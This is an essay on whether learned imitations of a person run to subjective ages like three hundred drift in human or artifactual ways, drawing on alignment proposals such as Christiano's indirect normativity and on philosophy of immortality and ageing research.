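# Learned imitations of people run past any age a human has reached

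## The idea of running a learned imitation of a person for centuries

An imitator is a machine-learning model that has learned to predict what a person would say or do next. Its operators then run it to produce such behaviour itself. A chatbot that answers in the voice of a particular novelist is a crude present-day example. A person's behaviour stops when they die, but an imitator runs until somebody switches it off, so it can continue past any age a human has reached.

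Suppose a developer collects everything a woman has written and said up to the age of forty, along with a record of many of her choices, and trains a model on this collection and a large amount of text by other people. At forty, she believes that she owes more to her family than to strangers, and that a promise to someone who has since died is still binding. The model gives both opinions when asked. The developer then runs it through simulated experience until its *subjective age* is three hundred. Subjective age is the number of years of experience a mind has lived through, regardless of calendar time or the state of any body. At three hundred, the model rejects both opinions and makes its choices accordingly.

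She might have come to the same views if she had lived that long, or the new views might have nothing to do with her. It is hard to tell which, partly because of what the developer has built.

### Training and running an imitator

Text enters a language model as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, written $\theta$, so that the tokens that did come next become more probable. It does this by lowering the sum

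$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the sum, and a token to which it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6, so the model pays most for what it had nearly ruled out. The same recipe works for acts as long as someone can write them down as symbols: a keystroke, a purchase, a vote.

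Forty years of one person's letters, messages and transcripts might come to millions of words, while the general text used to train language models runs to trillions. A developer would therefore normally train a model on the general text first and then on the person's record, so much of what the model produces in her voice will derive from other people's writing.

*Just Imitate Humans?*, a proposal posted on LessWrong (a forum that many AI safety researchers use), describes a cleaner set-up. A group of people in a house with a computer are shown images, videos and audio files, and they respond at the keyboard. Their keystrokes are the actions, and everything between two actions is an observation. A learning algorithm then picks the policy (a rule for choosing the next action from the history so far) that is most probable given the recordings. The operators freeze the policy once they are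 satisfied with it. The proposal assumes unlimited computing power and a set of candidate policies that includes the true one, but acknowledges that real systems would have to approximate.

To run the model, the operator supplies some history, draws a next token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the history, and repeats. In a simulated life, the environment's responses, such as a neighbour's answer, the news or a bill, also go into the history. A frozen model's parameters never change, so any change in its behaviour between the ages of forty and three hundred must come through the history, or through notes a memory system keeps of it. By then the model itself has generated most of that history.

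### Imitators and emulations

Much of the older writing on very long simulated lives is about emulations rather than learned imitations. An *emulation* is a copy of a particular brain's working, made by scanning that brain. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a discussion guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes the approach as "replicating a human brain in great detail". An imitator learns from behaviour, so building one requires no knowledge of the brain that produced it.

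One can likewise copy a mechanical clock either by duplicating its gears and spring or by recording the positions of its hands for a week and fitting a curve to them. Both copies will show the right time the following week. But if the original would start to lose time in its thirtieth year because its spring weakens, we would expect only the copy with a spring to do the same.

Even an emulation of a person's brain may not be safe at age three hundred. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog essay on how to give machines human values, uses hunger as an example. Its author is less charitable and thinks less clearly when hungry, which is a reason to leave hunger out of a model brain. But the capacity to suffer, including from hunger, also seems to be part of what grounds our sympathy for others, so there is a reason to keep it. The essay raises the concern that each such decision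 could shape the conclusions of a model that runs for hundreds of subjective years. The builders of an emulation can at least see some of these decisions and argue about them. Training an imitator makes them all at once, because the imitator learns only the parts of hunger that left a trace in the recorded words and acts.

### Why anyone would want such a long run

The best-known reason comes from *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. He wanted to write down a goal that a very powerful AI could pursue without obviously terrible results. Writing out human values directly seemed hopeless, so he defined the goal indirectly. He imagined placing a mathematical description of one human brain in an environment with an idealised computer of unlimited power, and letting it deliberate for as long as it needs. The AI's goal is the final result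 of that deliberation.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares this to defining a number as the count of primes below $2^{2^{100}}$, where the definition is exact although nobody can carry out the count. The AI would not have to carry out the deliberation either. One participant made this point in the discussion of *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, the post in which Christiano brought the idea to LessWrong: the AI can start on weak hardware and merely reason about the likely output, much as people can reason about a calculation they have no time to do. (Another participant replied that in practice it might have to run the thing after all.)

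Running the imitation for centuries would give it time for philosophical work that would take decades. People who expect dangerous AI soon may not have that long, and Christiano saw some virtue in leaving the work to somebody "on a more relaxed schedule". He did not think the result was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but he claimed that, as far as he knew, nobody had previously given a precise specification of a goal that was even "not terrible".

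Christiano's post refers to an emulation, but the machine it describes is somewhere between an emulation and an imitator. According to a commenter's account of the formal definition, the description of the brain comes from a brute-force search for a model that explains a person's neuroimaging data. Like an imitator, such a model is fitted to a finite recording, and although this recording is much richer, it would contain no data from the brain's third century.

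Critics noticed how much the scheme depends on what happens during the run. *Extrapolating values without outsourcing* complains that Christiano had formalised how to delegate the work safely to a group of uploaded humans, but had left open how they would do it. It proposes instead using neuroscience to identify the human decision procedure, then idealising that procedure by the procedure's own criteria, before anyone builds the AI. This seems at least as hard, but the complaint describes Christiano's scheme fairly. If the goal is whatever the run produces after centuries, any change in the simulated person's values during that time can affect the goal.

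*Just Imitate Humans?* proposes using imitators for a more practical purpose. Imitators could think much faster than people, and operators could make very many of them, so perhaps enough of them could keep anyone from building an unfriendly AI. The hope is that they would be safe because people generally are, an idea Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter later formalized mathematically. The proposal doesn't require any single copy to grow old, but at a thousand times human speed, a copy would go from age 40 to 300 in about three months.

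In the discussion under that proposal, its author argued that an imitator "only has to model humans in the scenarios they will actually be in". For ordinary office work, this reasonably answers the objection that imitation wastes effort on irrelevant detail. For a three-hundred-year run, the same argument counts against imitation, because being three hundred is one of those scenarios and the people in the house can't supply an example of it. Another participant worried that humans are themselves unsafe in extreme or unusual circumstances, and that imitations of them would be too.

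### Ten thousand years of thinking

A long run is worthwhile only if the imitation still has judgement one would want at the end. The danger is usually called *value drift*. LessWrong's *Value Drift* page uses the term for changes, often unintended, in the values or goals of people and AI systems over time. Here it means any lasting change, including an improvement, in what a person or model cares about or chooses, so the woman's imitator has drifted even if it is right about promises to the dead.

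Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, raised the matter in *Would I think for ten thousand years?*, which he posted on LessWrong in February 2019. He had often encountered plans that leave key decisions to idealised versions of ourselves, given a great deal of simulated time to think. When he objected, people told him that any safe design needs a lot of thinking anyway, so a copy might as well do it. He answered that "more thinking" covers two different activities. Ten copies of Armstrong who each spend a subjective week on a theorem and return a proof or a counterexample have little opportunity to become different people, but a copy who thinks about morality for ten thousand years could easily become one, and the plan is to do whatever that copy concludes. For cases in between, Armstrong thought one could use some common sense about how long the thinking lasts, what it is about, and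 how much output comes back. He also remarked in passing that it is hard to say what "a copy of Stuart Armstrong" thinking for that long even means, and this difficulty is most of the problem for a learned imitation.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer and frequent contributor to the forum, replied that the copy could spend its first few years working out how to guard against drift for the rest. He thought isolation was a more urgent problem, because a person thinking alone would probably go crazy within a few years. The planners would first have to decide who else to include and how the group should deal with one another. Armstrong largely agreed about the social side. He said everyone would see the flaws in a proposal to lock safety researchers in a house without internet for ten years, but the same people become oddly relaxed when the house is a simulation.

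Readers of Christiano's 2012 post had already discussed some of these problems. One imagined being kidnapped and shut in a box for life to answer a moral question, falling mentally ill after ten years, and giving the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that someone with unlimited computing power would begin by creating very pleasant surroundings and a community to work with. Another reader thought this far too hard, since the first person would have to organise a whole society of simulated people while keeping their own values steady. Christiano himself suggested a subtler way that values could drift. Someone who wakes up beside an infinitely powerful computer will soon realise that their situation is hypothetical, and may then change their mind about how much hypothetical people matter. Years later he described a lesser drawback of the 2012 version, which is that it relies on imagined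 people who are very unlike real ones and might reach bad conclusions.

One commenter on Armstrong's post suggested running many copies from slightly different starting conditions, for anything between a week and ten thousand years, and checking how far they agree before reading their conclusions. This is sensible for emulations, but copies of one imitator share their training and may agree on something that came from it. Another commenter worried more that values would harden than that they would drift. He said people form their values in youth and then defend them as a closed system, and he doubted that ageing brain cells explain all of this. So if an imitator still holds every one of its opinions at three hundred, that alone doesn't show it is faithful, since the person might have changed their mind.

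Nearly all of these worries are about what centuries would do to a human mind. They depend on the assumption that the simulation would react to solitude, power or boredom as the person would, and that assumption needs a separate argument when the simulation is a learned imitation.

### Two ways to be three hundred

Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122, had the longest life that researchers have verified. That age is the *edge of the record*, the greatest age at which any human has left behaviour to learn from. The imitated woman's own record ends at forty. A model can use data on how other people aged to imitate her between forty and 122, but it has no data on anyone older. Its predictions past the edge are *extrapolation*, which means prediction for inputs outside the range of the training data.

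A developer can take an imitator past any age a human has reached in two ways. The easier is a *stated age*, where the developer writes in the prompt that the model is three hundred years old. The model can answer immediately, but it has accumulated no experience. Its general training text contains characters of that age, including vampires, elves and the patriarchs of Genesis, and the model may produce a weary immortal because that is how such characters talk in books. The stated age may also have no effect, so that the model continues to sound like a forty-year-old.

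The other way is an *accumulated run*, in which the model reaches three hundred through simulated experience, each step built on the last. Small errors are more likely to be the problem here, because each odd remark enters the history and makes another more likely. Memory is also a problem. At 10,000 words a day, spoken, heard and thought, 260 years come to about 950 million words. A model that could process a million words at once would have access to only about a thousandth of that life at a time, and software would have to select which part. If it summarised the history in a way that kept quarrels and dropped quiet afternoons, it could make any imitation bitter over two centuries.

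An accumulated run can also have the effects of a stated age. If the simulated diary carries dates, the model can work out how old it is meant to be and again draw on vampire fiction. An answer given at a stated age of three hundred, whether strange or calm, is therefore poor evidence about what an accumulated run would produce.

The woman's imitator reached the age of three hundred through an accumulated run. Its new opinions, such as that promises to the dead no longer bind, may reflect a human tendency, meaning that she would probably have changed in the same way given the same experiences. Or they may be an artifact of the model, its training or its memory system, and correspond to nothing in her.

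## What would make drift at age three hundred a human tendency

### Comparing the person with the imitator

The claim that the woman would probably have changed in the same way is about two sets of probabilities. Let $h$ be her history up to some moment, meaning everything that has happened to her and everything she has done. Write $p(a \mid h)$ for the probability that she would do or say $a$ next after living through $h$, and $q(a \mid h)$ for the probability that the imitator would. Training is meant to bring $q$ close to $p$ on the histories in her record.

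Suppose we ask an imitator of a woman whether a promise to someone who has since died is still binding, first after a history that ends when she is forty and then after one that continues it to three hundred. The imitator gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 at forty and 0.2 at three hundred. This drift is a human tendency if the woman's own probability would have fallen from 0.9 to about 0.2 over the same history, and an artifact if hers would have stayed near 0.9.

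Many cases will be mixtures. Writing $\Delta$ for the change between forty and three hundred,

$$\Delta q = \Delta p + \Delta (q - p).$$

The left side is the drift an observer sees in the imitator. On the right, $\Delta p$ is the part the woman would have shared, and $\Delta(q-p)$ is the change in the imitator's error. If she would have gone from 0.9 to 0.6, then $-0.7 = -0.3 - 0.4$, and a little under half of the drift is hers. The equation is true by definition, but it shows that a constant error adds nothing to the drift. If the imitator was already wrong about her at forty and is wrong by the same amount at three hundred, it is a poor likeness, but its drift is still human.

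The comparison has to be between distributions because one person could go many ways. Imagine a hundred lives that all start from the woman at forty. In sixty of them she gives up her opinion about promises, and in forty she keeps it. Now run the imitator a hundred times and suppose it gives the opinion up every time. No single run looks wrong, since she might well have done the same, but the hundred together are wrong. A standard measure of the gap is the total variation distance,

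$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a |p(a) - q(a)|,$$

which is 0 when the two distributions agree and 1 when they have nothing in common. Here it is 0.4. The artifact is in the spread: the imitator has turned a likely change into a certain one.

Comparing the woman and the imitator on the same history can miss a difference in how they act, because $h$ includes her own acts, and in an accumulated run the imitator has chosen them. Suppose that each year the woman has a one in a thousand chance of breaking with her family for good, and the imitator has a one in a hundred chance. Over 260 years, she would break with them in about 23% of lives and the imitator in about 93%. After such a break, a person may well conclude that she owes her family no more than she owes strangers. So $p$ and $q$ could agree perfectly from then on, and the comparison would show a human tendency, even though the woman would probably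 never have had that history.

To catch this, we can let each of them make their own life from forty onwards in the same surroundings. The probability that the woman lives a particular life is

$$\prod_t p(a_t \mid h_t)\, e(o_t \mid h_t, a_t),$$

where $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$, $a_t$ is her act and $e$ gives the probability that the surroundings respond with $o_t$. Putting $q$ in place of $p$ gives the imitator's lives. If the opinions at three hundred, taken over all these lives, differ between the two, then some of the drift is an artifact, however sensibly the imitator reacts to the past it has made for itself. Comparing on a shared history is still useful for finding where the trouble is. But "given the same experiences" has to mean the same starting point and the same kind of world, or an imitator could excuse any change by first doing something out of character.

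### Drift caused by the setting

The woman might also change exactly as the imitator does, but only because the simulated life is one no human should have to lead. Suppose the developer saved money on the environment, and the simulated woman spends 260 years in a village with a dozen neighbours who repeat the same few remarks. She grows cold and stops caring what happens to strangers. A real woman in that village would too. So $p$ moves with $q$ and the imitator is faithful, but the developer still learns nothing from the result about how three centuries of tolerable life would change her. Wei Dai's solitary thinker, who goes crazy within a few years, would be another case.

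A developer can distinguish drift caused by the setting from other human drift by changing the setting while keeping the person the same. If the person would grow cold in the village but not in a large town full of inventive people, the village caused the coldness. The developer should then fix the simulation rather than the model, because retraining the model to stay warm in the village would make it less like her.

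Change in a setting can be a problem as well as monotony. Benjamin Mitchell-Yellin argues in *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality* that the most pressing threat to a meaningful immortal life is change in what the world has to offer, and that repetition is a lesser one. He is writing about meaning, but the point also applies to drift. A simulation that invents three centuries of news could take away the woman's trade, her language and every institution she cared about, leaving her to find new things to value or do without.

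A real woman of three hundred would have seen much of that too, so it would be a mistake to dismiss every change that the world forces on her. The village is inhuman because hardly any actual long life would resemble it. People could reasonably disagree about a wide range of other settings, partly because nobody knows what an ordinary life of three hundred years is like.

### Artificial constancy

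Now suppose the imitator says yes with probability 0.9 at both forty and three hundred, while the woman's own probability would have fallen from 0.9 to 0.2. An observer watching for drift would see none, but the imitator's error has grown from 0 to 0.7. The error would be just as large if the woman had stayed at 0.9 and the imitator had fallen to 0.2. This failure is called *artificial constancy*, because the imitator's values stay the same when the person's would have changed.

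At ordinary ages, we can easily see when an imitator has wrongly stayed the same, because we can compare it with the real person. Pereira and Timmerman (2020), in *The (un)desirability of immortality*, a review of the philosophical debate about endless life, mention that one of them wanted as a child to play soccer professionally and had no idea what being a philosopher involved. An imitator trained on that child and run forward to forty would be a bad imitation of the adult if it were still set on professional soccer. No one has lived to three hundred, so at that age we have no real person to compare with and could easily mistake an imitator that stays the same for an accurate one.

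Developers might also introduce this failure on purpose. Someone worried about value drift could train the imitator to keep giving the answers it gave at forty, and it would then pass every check for drift. This is fine for some uses. If the woman wants her present wishes carried out after her death, she may prefer a steward who never reconsiders them. But the purpose of running the imitator for centuries was to find out what she would think after much more experience, and an imitator whose answers can't change can't show that.

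But people also keep some of their values for life, and a few may keep nearly all of them. Her love of her sister could survive anything. So constancy is no more suspicious in itself than change, and we need to know $p$ to judge either.

### Whether there is a woman of three hundred to compare with

At forty, $p(a \mid h)$ has a plain meaning, since the woman was there and somebody could have asked her. At three hundred, it describes what she would have said if she had lived for centuries, which nobody has. Philosophers call such claims counterfactuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the example of what would have happened if Martin Luther King had died when he was stabbed in 1958. The entry says there are deep unanswered questions about counterfactuals in general, and "if she had lived to three hundred" has the further problem that it doesn't start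 from a definite event, as the King example does.

A woman might have reached three hundred in different ways. A treatment at forty might have stopped her ageing, so that she has had a forty-year-old's body and hormones for 260 years. Or she might have aged at a quarter of the usual rate from forty onwards, so that at three hundred she is as frail as a woman of 105. There is no reason to expect these two women to agree about risk or family.

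Her memory is also unspecified. *Goldfish Pool Immortality* (2014), a philosophical blog post, points out that a human brain has around eighty billion neurons and can hold only so much, so anyone who went on living as a human would eventually forget almost everything. A woman who has forgotten what she promised, or to whom, may think differently about promises to the dead than a woman whose brain capacity has been enlarged. If she is the only person who doesn't age, she'll have outlived everyone she ever made a promise to, whereas in a society where everybody lives for centuries, she may know hardly anyone who has died.

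At ordinary ages, we don't need to specify the condition of the body, because biology determines it. For a run to age three hundred, we would have to write $p(a \mid h, c)$, where $c$ covers her physical condition and her capacity for memory, and also specify which $e$ describes the people around her.

One response is that there is no fact about what she would value at three hundred until somebody supplies these things. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine illustrated the difficulty by imagining Caesar in command in a modern war. We could say that he would use the atom bomb, or that he would use catapults. Either sounds reasonable, depending on whether we hold fixed his ruthlessness or his equipment, and we can't learn from his life which to hold fixed. In the same way, "at three hundred she would be weary of everything" and "at three hundred she would be as curious as ever" might both be fair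 descriptions of different women.

The natural reply is to fix the conditions and ask again. Suppose a woman's body stays at forty, her memory is an ordinary human one, and she lives in a large town where everybody else is long-lived too. She could still lead many different lives there, which is why $p$ is a distribution, but on this view there is a fact about what that distribution is, even if no one ever learns it. August Gorman, a philosopher who works on unusual psychologies, takes a position on immortality that fits well with this view. Gorman thinks a person might escape boredom by taking on endlessly interesting projects or by rekindling old ones after forgetting them, but that this depends on traits she is probably in no good position to assess now. So nobody can be confident about her own prospects, and this ignorance presupposes that there is a fact about what they are.

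Some philosophers would dispute even this, because they hold that a conditional claim expresses how confident someone is in one thing if they suppose another, and cannot itself be true or false. If they are right, $p$ at three hundred is at best a well-informed estimate rather than a fact, though one estimate can still be much better reasoned than another.

The reply seems right about each version with fixed conditions, and the sceptics seem right about the bare phrase "at three hundred". If both are right, the same drift can be a human tendency under one set of conditions and an artifact under another, so anyone who calls it an artifact should say which version of the woman they mean. We can call some drift an artifact without first settling how her ageing was stopped, for example if the imitator begins to end its letters to friends by asking whether there is anything else it can help with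 today.

It is also unclear what it would mean for a prediction of $p$ to be nearly right. One researcher thought Christiano's plan of having an AI pursue the outcome of a very long deliberation was worth exploring, but pointed out that predicting that outcome exactly might be computationally infeasible, and that it is hard to say what a valid "approximate prediction" is without first specifying the goal in some other way. We can measure how far off a forecast of what she'll say next week is by waiting a week, but we can never check a forecast for her third century. Christiano answered that the AI needn't predict the output. It could treat the output as unknown and choose whatever action looks best given its uncertainty.

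This is a decent answer for a system that weighs possibilities before it acts, but it works less well for an imitator. Suppose her record leaves even odds between two women, one who would never give up her view about promises and one who would certainly have given it up by two hundred. A well-trained imitator assigns 0.5 to each answer, which correctly expresses its ignorance but describes neither woman. When the operator runs the imitator forward, a random draw eventually picks an answer, the answer enters the history, and the run continues as one of the two women. If the draw picked the wrong woman, any drift is an artifact by the definition above, even though the imitator made the best possible use of its evidence.

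### Elina Makropulos at 342

The best-known case in the philosophical literature is Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek. Her father, a court physician, tried out an elixir of life on her, and she is 342 when the play takes place. She is cold and indifferent, and singing and silence are the same to her. She refuses to take the elixir again and dies. Bernard Williams used her in a 1973 essay to argue that an endless life would be unlivable. His argument includes a prediction about what people would become, which is a claim about $p$ and separate from the question of whether such a life is worth having.

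Williams distinguishes desires that matter only if one is going to stay alive, such as the desire for water, from *categorical* desires, which give a person a reason to stay alive, such as the desire to finish a novel or see one's children grow up. As Pereira and Timmerman set out his reasoning, every categorical desire is exhaustible, in the sense that with enough time a person will either satisfy it or lose interest. So anyone who goes on living will eventually either be intolerably bored or have acquired new categorical desires. Elina was bored because everything that could happen and make sense to a woman of 42 with her character had already happened to her. (Williams has her stuck at 42; Pereira and Timmerman give 37.) The condition about character is important. As Tanyi (2013) puts the claim, any individual whose character stays constant will sooner or later make the same choice as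 Elina.

So Williams predicts that by some age a person will either be bored or have become a rather different person. He rules out only someone who keeps her character and stays keen on life. On his account, an imitator of Elina trained on her first 42 years would be unfaithful if at 342 it had the same character and was still keen on life, and its enthusiasm would be a case of artificial constancy.

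The philosopher John Martin Fischer thinks such a person is possible. He grants that some pleasures, perhaps including climbing Everest, are *self-exhausting*, meaning that once or a few times is enough. Others are *repeatable*, such as hearing a favourite song, provided one doesn't play it on a loop. According to the summary of the Polish version of his essay, *Dlaczego nieśmiertelność nie jest taka zła* ("Why immortality is not so bad"), if experiences are varied and spread out enough, there is no more reason to expect boredom in an endless life than in a finite one. He and Mitchell-Yellin add that some projects, such as reading novels, never run out, because people will have published new ones by the time anyone has finished the old ones. In *Should You Choose to Live Forever*, a book-length debate with Cave, Fischer still maintains that radically longer lives can be both desirable and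 recognisably human.

Suppose the imitator of Elina is bored at 342. If Williams is right and her character hasn't changed, her boredom is a human tendency. If Fischer is right, we need to know what the simulation gave her to do. If it offered the same four operas for three centuries, the setting caused her boredom, but if it offered plenty of variety, sensibly spaced, the boredom looks like an artifact of the imitation.

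Memory could change the verdict again. Christopher Belshaw, whose objection Pereira and Timmerman discuss, says that being bored by *Hamlet* at the twentieth viewing depends on remembering the other nineteen in some detail. A person with an ordinary brain would forget most of them over the centuries, and *Goldfish Pool Immortality* claims that anyone with a bad enough memory can repeatedly enjoy even meeting someone for the first time. An imitator's memory system may keep a note of every performance. If those notes cause its boredom, an Elina with a human memory would not have been bored, and the boredom is an artifact of the memory system rather than a human tendency.

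Much of the disagreement over Elina is about conditions that the story never fixes. Her coldness may also come partly from being the only one of her kind and having to keep changing her name. But Shelly Kagan and Fischer could agree on every detail of the setting and her memory and still differ about $p$. Kagan thinks that after seeing enough Picassos, a person will find nothing that engages her afresh, even in a painting she hasn't seen. Fischer thinks this is no more likely than getting tired of friendship. Three hundred years seems rather short for someone to lose all her interests, even if a million would be enough, and people vary enormously in how easily they get bored. But that is a guess based on much shorter lives. Elina is no evidence either way, since Čapek made her up, though she may well be among the fictional immortals in a language model's training data.

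### Why the origin of a change matters

At forty, the woman might be told that she will have given up her view about promises by three hundred. If she learns that the change came from 260 years of promises kept and broken, several funerals, and arguments with people she respected, she may decide that her older self knows better and endorse this human drift as growth. She has no reason to defer to the result if it is an artifact of software that kept leaving the funerals out of its summaries of her past.

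Asking the imitator at three hundred whether it endorses its opinions won't help, because it will probably approve of them wherever they came from. The forty-year-old's approval is the one that counts, and she has to approve of the process that leads to the later opinions, since she doesn't yet hold them.

Pereira and Timmerman retell a thought experiment by the philosopher Jeff McMahan. You are twenty and have an illness that will kill you within five years. A treatment would give you about sixty more happy years, but as a side effect you will hate the sports you like, love the music you despise and lose touch with your closest friends. Pereira and Timmerman expect most people to hesitate or refuse. Yet many people change about as much between twenty and eighty without any treatment, and few of them would rather have died at 25 to avoid it. People may object to the treatment because it changes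 someone all at once, for reasons unconnected with anything she has lived through. Drift that is an artifact of the imitation is also unconnected with anything the person has lived through, even when it is gradual.

Knowing that a change is gradual doesn't settle much. Sophie-Grace Chappell compares a person's projects to the threads of a rope, none of which needs to run the whole length, so someone of thirty can have reason to care about the person she will be at a thousand. Pereira and Timmerman respond with an earlier remark by Marya Schechtman that people can lose their identity slowly as well as quickly. They imagine slowly turning into a political extremist, or becoming obsessed with golf. Both happen to real people, and the younger self would be right to dread the first even though it is a human tendency. So calling a change human only makes it a candidate for growth, and there may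 be several candidates. If the woman would give up her opinion in sixty lives out of a hundred and keep it in the other forty, she can't defer to all of her possible older selves. At some point somebody has to choose, quite possibly the woman herself at age forty.

One could object that whether the drift is a human tendency doesn't matter if the resulting values are good. We don't reject a proof because the mathematician had a fever when he found it. If the imitator at three hundred is kinder and more honest than the woman it imitates ever was, it seems perverse to prefer a faithful copy of a woman who grew bitter.

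The objection is right about a proof, because anyone competent can check the steps. It would also be right about a moral argument if the imitator could state it and people today could follow it and found it convincing. They could then accept the conclusion on its merits, wherever it came from. But the developer paid for 260 years of simulated life because people today couldn't reach or check the conclusion themselves. Their main reason to believe it is that a sensible woman arrived at it after a very long time. If she didn't, they lose that reason, though the conclusion could still be true.

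How much of the objection remains depends on what one thinks values are. Someone who believes there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion can treat a value's origin only as evidence of whether it is correct, and can welcome an artifact that happens to be correct. Many philosophers think instead that what is good for a person depends on what she would care about after suitable reflection. On that view, an artifact that gives her a value she would never have reached is wrong for her, however attractive the value looks to others.

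## Why records of human lives leave age three hundred open

A developer who wants to know what the woman would think at three hundred has her record up to forty and the records of many other people, some of whom lived to be very old. The argument below is that the developer can't find the answer by the obvious method, which is to see how people change as they get older and continue the trend.

1. The records stop at about age 122.
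2. Many different rules connecting age to behaviour fit the records equally well.
3. These rules give different answers at age three hundred.
4. So the records do not settle which answer is right.

Philosophers call this *underdetermination*, meaning that the evidence fits several theories and gives no reason to prefer one. But one of the rules may well be true, and there may be reasons outside the records to believe it.

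Records of human lives become sparse well before they end. About one centenarian in a thousand reaches 110, and researchers have verified only one person, Jeanne Calment, past 120. Some dispute her age, but if they are right, the records just end a few years earlier. People who reach 110 are also unusual in that they typically stay free of the major diseases of old age until near the end of their lives, so they may be a poor guide to how anyone else would have turned out at that age.

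The argument applies only where rules that a sensible person could believe give different answers. Nobody has records of next Tuesday either, but the rules that anyone takes seriously mostly agree about it. They also agree about some things at age three hundred, for example that the woman will still think seven and five make twelve. For matters like these, the third premise is false and the records are good enough.

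### Three rules for one trait

Suppose psychologists measure how strongly people prefer the company of those they know to that of strangers. They set the average score at age twenty to 0 and measure differences in standard deviations, the typical spread among people of the same age. By age eighty, the average has risen to 0.6. These numbers are invented, but a rise of this kind is realistic.

One rule that fits is a straight line, on which the score rises by 0.01 a year:

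$$f_1(\text{age}) = 0.01\,(\text{age} - 20).$$

Another is a curve that rises faster at first and then levels off just below 1:

$$f_2(\text{age}) = 1 - e^{-(\text{age} - 20)/65.5}.$$

Under a third rule, a person's score depends only on how many years she has left, $r$. The score is $0.01\,(70 - r)$, or 0 if she has more than seventy years left. For simplicity, we assume that everyone in the records dies at ninety, so a twenty-year-old has seventy years left and an eighty-year-old has ten.

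| Rule | Age 20 | Age 50 | Age 80 | Age 300, with centuries ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 2.80 |
| Levelling curve | 0 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Time left | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 |

If scores follow a bell curve, the first woman prefers familiar company more strongly than 99.7% of twenty-year-olds and would hardly want to meet anyone new. The second prefers it more strongly than about 84% of them. The third is as open to strangers as the average twenty-year-old.

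By age three hundred, the woman's imitator was producing the opinion that she owes her family no more than she owes strangers. Liking someone's company is different from owing them something, but if the two tend to go together, the new opinion looks like a human tendency under the third rule and an artifact under the first.

More data would help a little. The line and the curve are never more than about 0.07 apart between ages twenty and eighty. The average of $n$ people's scores has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so it takes about 900 people aged fifty to make the gap at that age twice the standard error. A large survey can include that many, but errors from other sources, such as who agrees to take part, could easily be as big as the gap. A curve that levels off more slowly, $2.315\,(1 - e^{-(\text{age}-20)/200})$, gives 0.32 at fifty, 0.60 at eighty and 1.74 at three hundred, and distinguishing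 it from the line takes about 8,000 people aged fifty. Curves that level off even more slowly are closer still to the line.

Records of very old people would be more informative. At age 122, the line gives 1.02 and the levelling curve gives 0.79. About 75 people of that age would be enough to tell the two apart, but there has been only one.

When everyone dies at ninety, the line and the time-left rule agree at every age from twenty to eighty, so no amount of data from those ages can separate them. Real people die at different ages, and some know in advance that they will die young, so researchers can tell the two apart.

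### What comes along with years lived

Time left is only one of the things that change as people get older. A woman of eighty has eighty years of experience, an eighty-year-old body and probably few years left to live, and she grew up in a different era. These factors vary together (statisticians call them *confounded*), so the rise of 0.6 could come from any one of them or from a mixture.

At three hundred, the score depends heavily on the cause. Take a woman of that age whose body stopped ageing at forty and who has centuries ahead of her. If experience drives the trait, she scores 2.8 or 0.99, depending on the shape of the curve. If approaching death drives it, she scores 0. If the ageing of the body drives it, she stays at 0.20, the line's value at forty. If she had instead aged slowly and had the body of a woman of 105, the line would give 0.85. The cause might also be her generation.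 In that case, today's eighty-year-olds already scored 0.6 at twenty, nobody's score changes with age, and she again stays at 0.20.

One might hope to separate generation from age by following the same people for decades, but this doesn't fully work. For any entry in any record,

$$\text{age} + \text{year of birth} - \text{calendar year} = 0,$$

and we can add any multiple of zero to a rule without changing what it says about the data. So "the score rises by 0.01 with each year of age" fits exactly as well as "the score is 0.01 lower for each later year of birth, and everybody's score rises by 0.01 with each calendar year". On the second description people change because the times do. A woman who spent 260 years in a simulated village where nothing ever happened would then not change at all.

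The paper *Perceptions of the Future and Health Behavior in Adulthood* notes that several theories of adult development treat chronological age as at best a proxy for the ageing process. On this view, people change because of what happens to them, and age indicates roughly when those things tend to happen.

Some lives separate a few of the factors that usually come together in old age, such as long experience, a declining body and little time left. Kennedy and Mather (2026), in *About time?*, mention people with critical illnesses, people about to move away and students near the end of their degrees, all of whom have shown emotional patterns like those of older adults. A student about to graduate has a young body and not much experience, but she has little time left in that place. No recorded life combines long experience with a healthy body and centuries still to come, so an imitator trained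 on every record in the world would still have no example of that combination. Even if it learned how people change rather than just how they behave at each age, it would have to learn this from the same lives, in which these factors are confounded.

### Experiments on time left

Psychologists cannot give anyone three hundred years of experience, but they can change how much time people think they have left. Much of this work tests *socioemotional selectivity theory*, which Laura Carstensen, a psychologist at Stanford, developed with colleagues. *Taking time seriously* (1999) divides social goals into two broad kinds, learning things and managing emotions. It argues that people prioritize learning when they see their time as open-ended, and emotion when they see it as limited. Older people usually prefer the company of family to that of interesting strangers, and the theory's explanation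 is that they have less time left.

In the usual test, participants choose whether to spend a free half hour with a close relative, a recent acquaintance who seems to have much in common with them, or a writer whose book they have read. When Carstensen asked 380 people aged 11 to 92 to choose between familiar and new partners, the older ones chose familiar partners most often. That result alone is confounded in all the ways described above.

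Fung, Carstensen and Lutz (1999), in *Influence of time on social preferences*, changed only how much time people imagined they had. They asked older adults to imagine that their doctor had just called about a medical advance that would give them about twenty more years of life, and then to choose whom to spend time with. The older adults' usual preference for familiar company disappeared, and their choices resembled those of younger people. Younger adults who imagined that they were about to move away chose familiar company about as much as older adults did.

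The participants' age, experience and generation stayed the same during the telephone call. So for this one preference, expected time left seems to explain much of the age difference, which is a reason to take the third rule in the table seriously.

Still, the experiment is weak evidence about life at three hundred. Twenty years is a small part of the extra life such a person would have. The participants also only imagined those years, much as a model given an age in its prompt has not lived through the years it implies. Someone who really received the extra time might be thrilled for a month and then go back to seeing her sister. The experiment also held experience fixed, so it can't show what another two centuries of experience would do.

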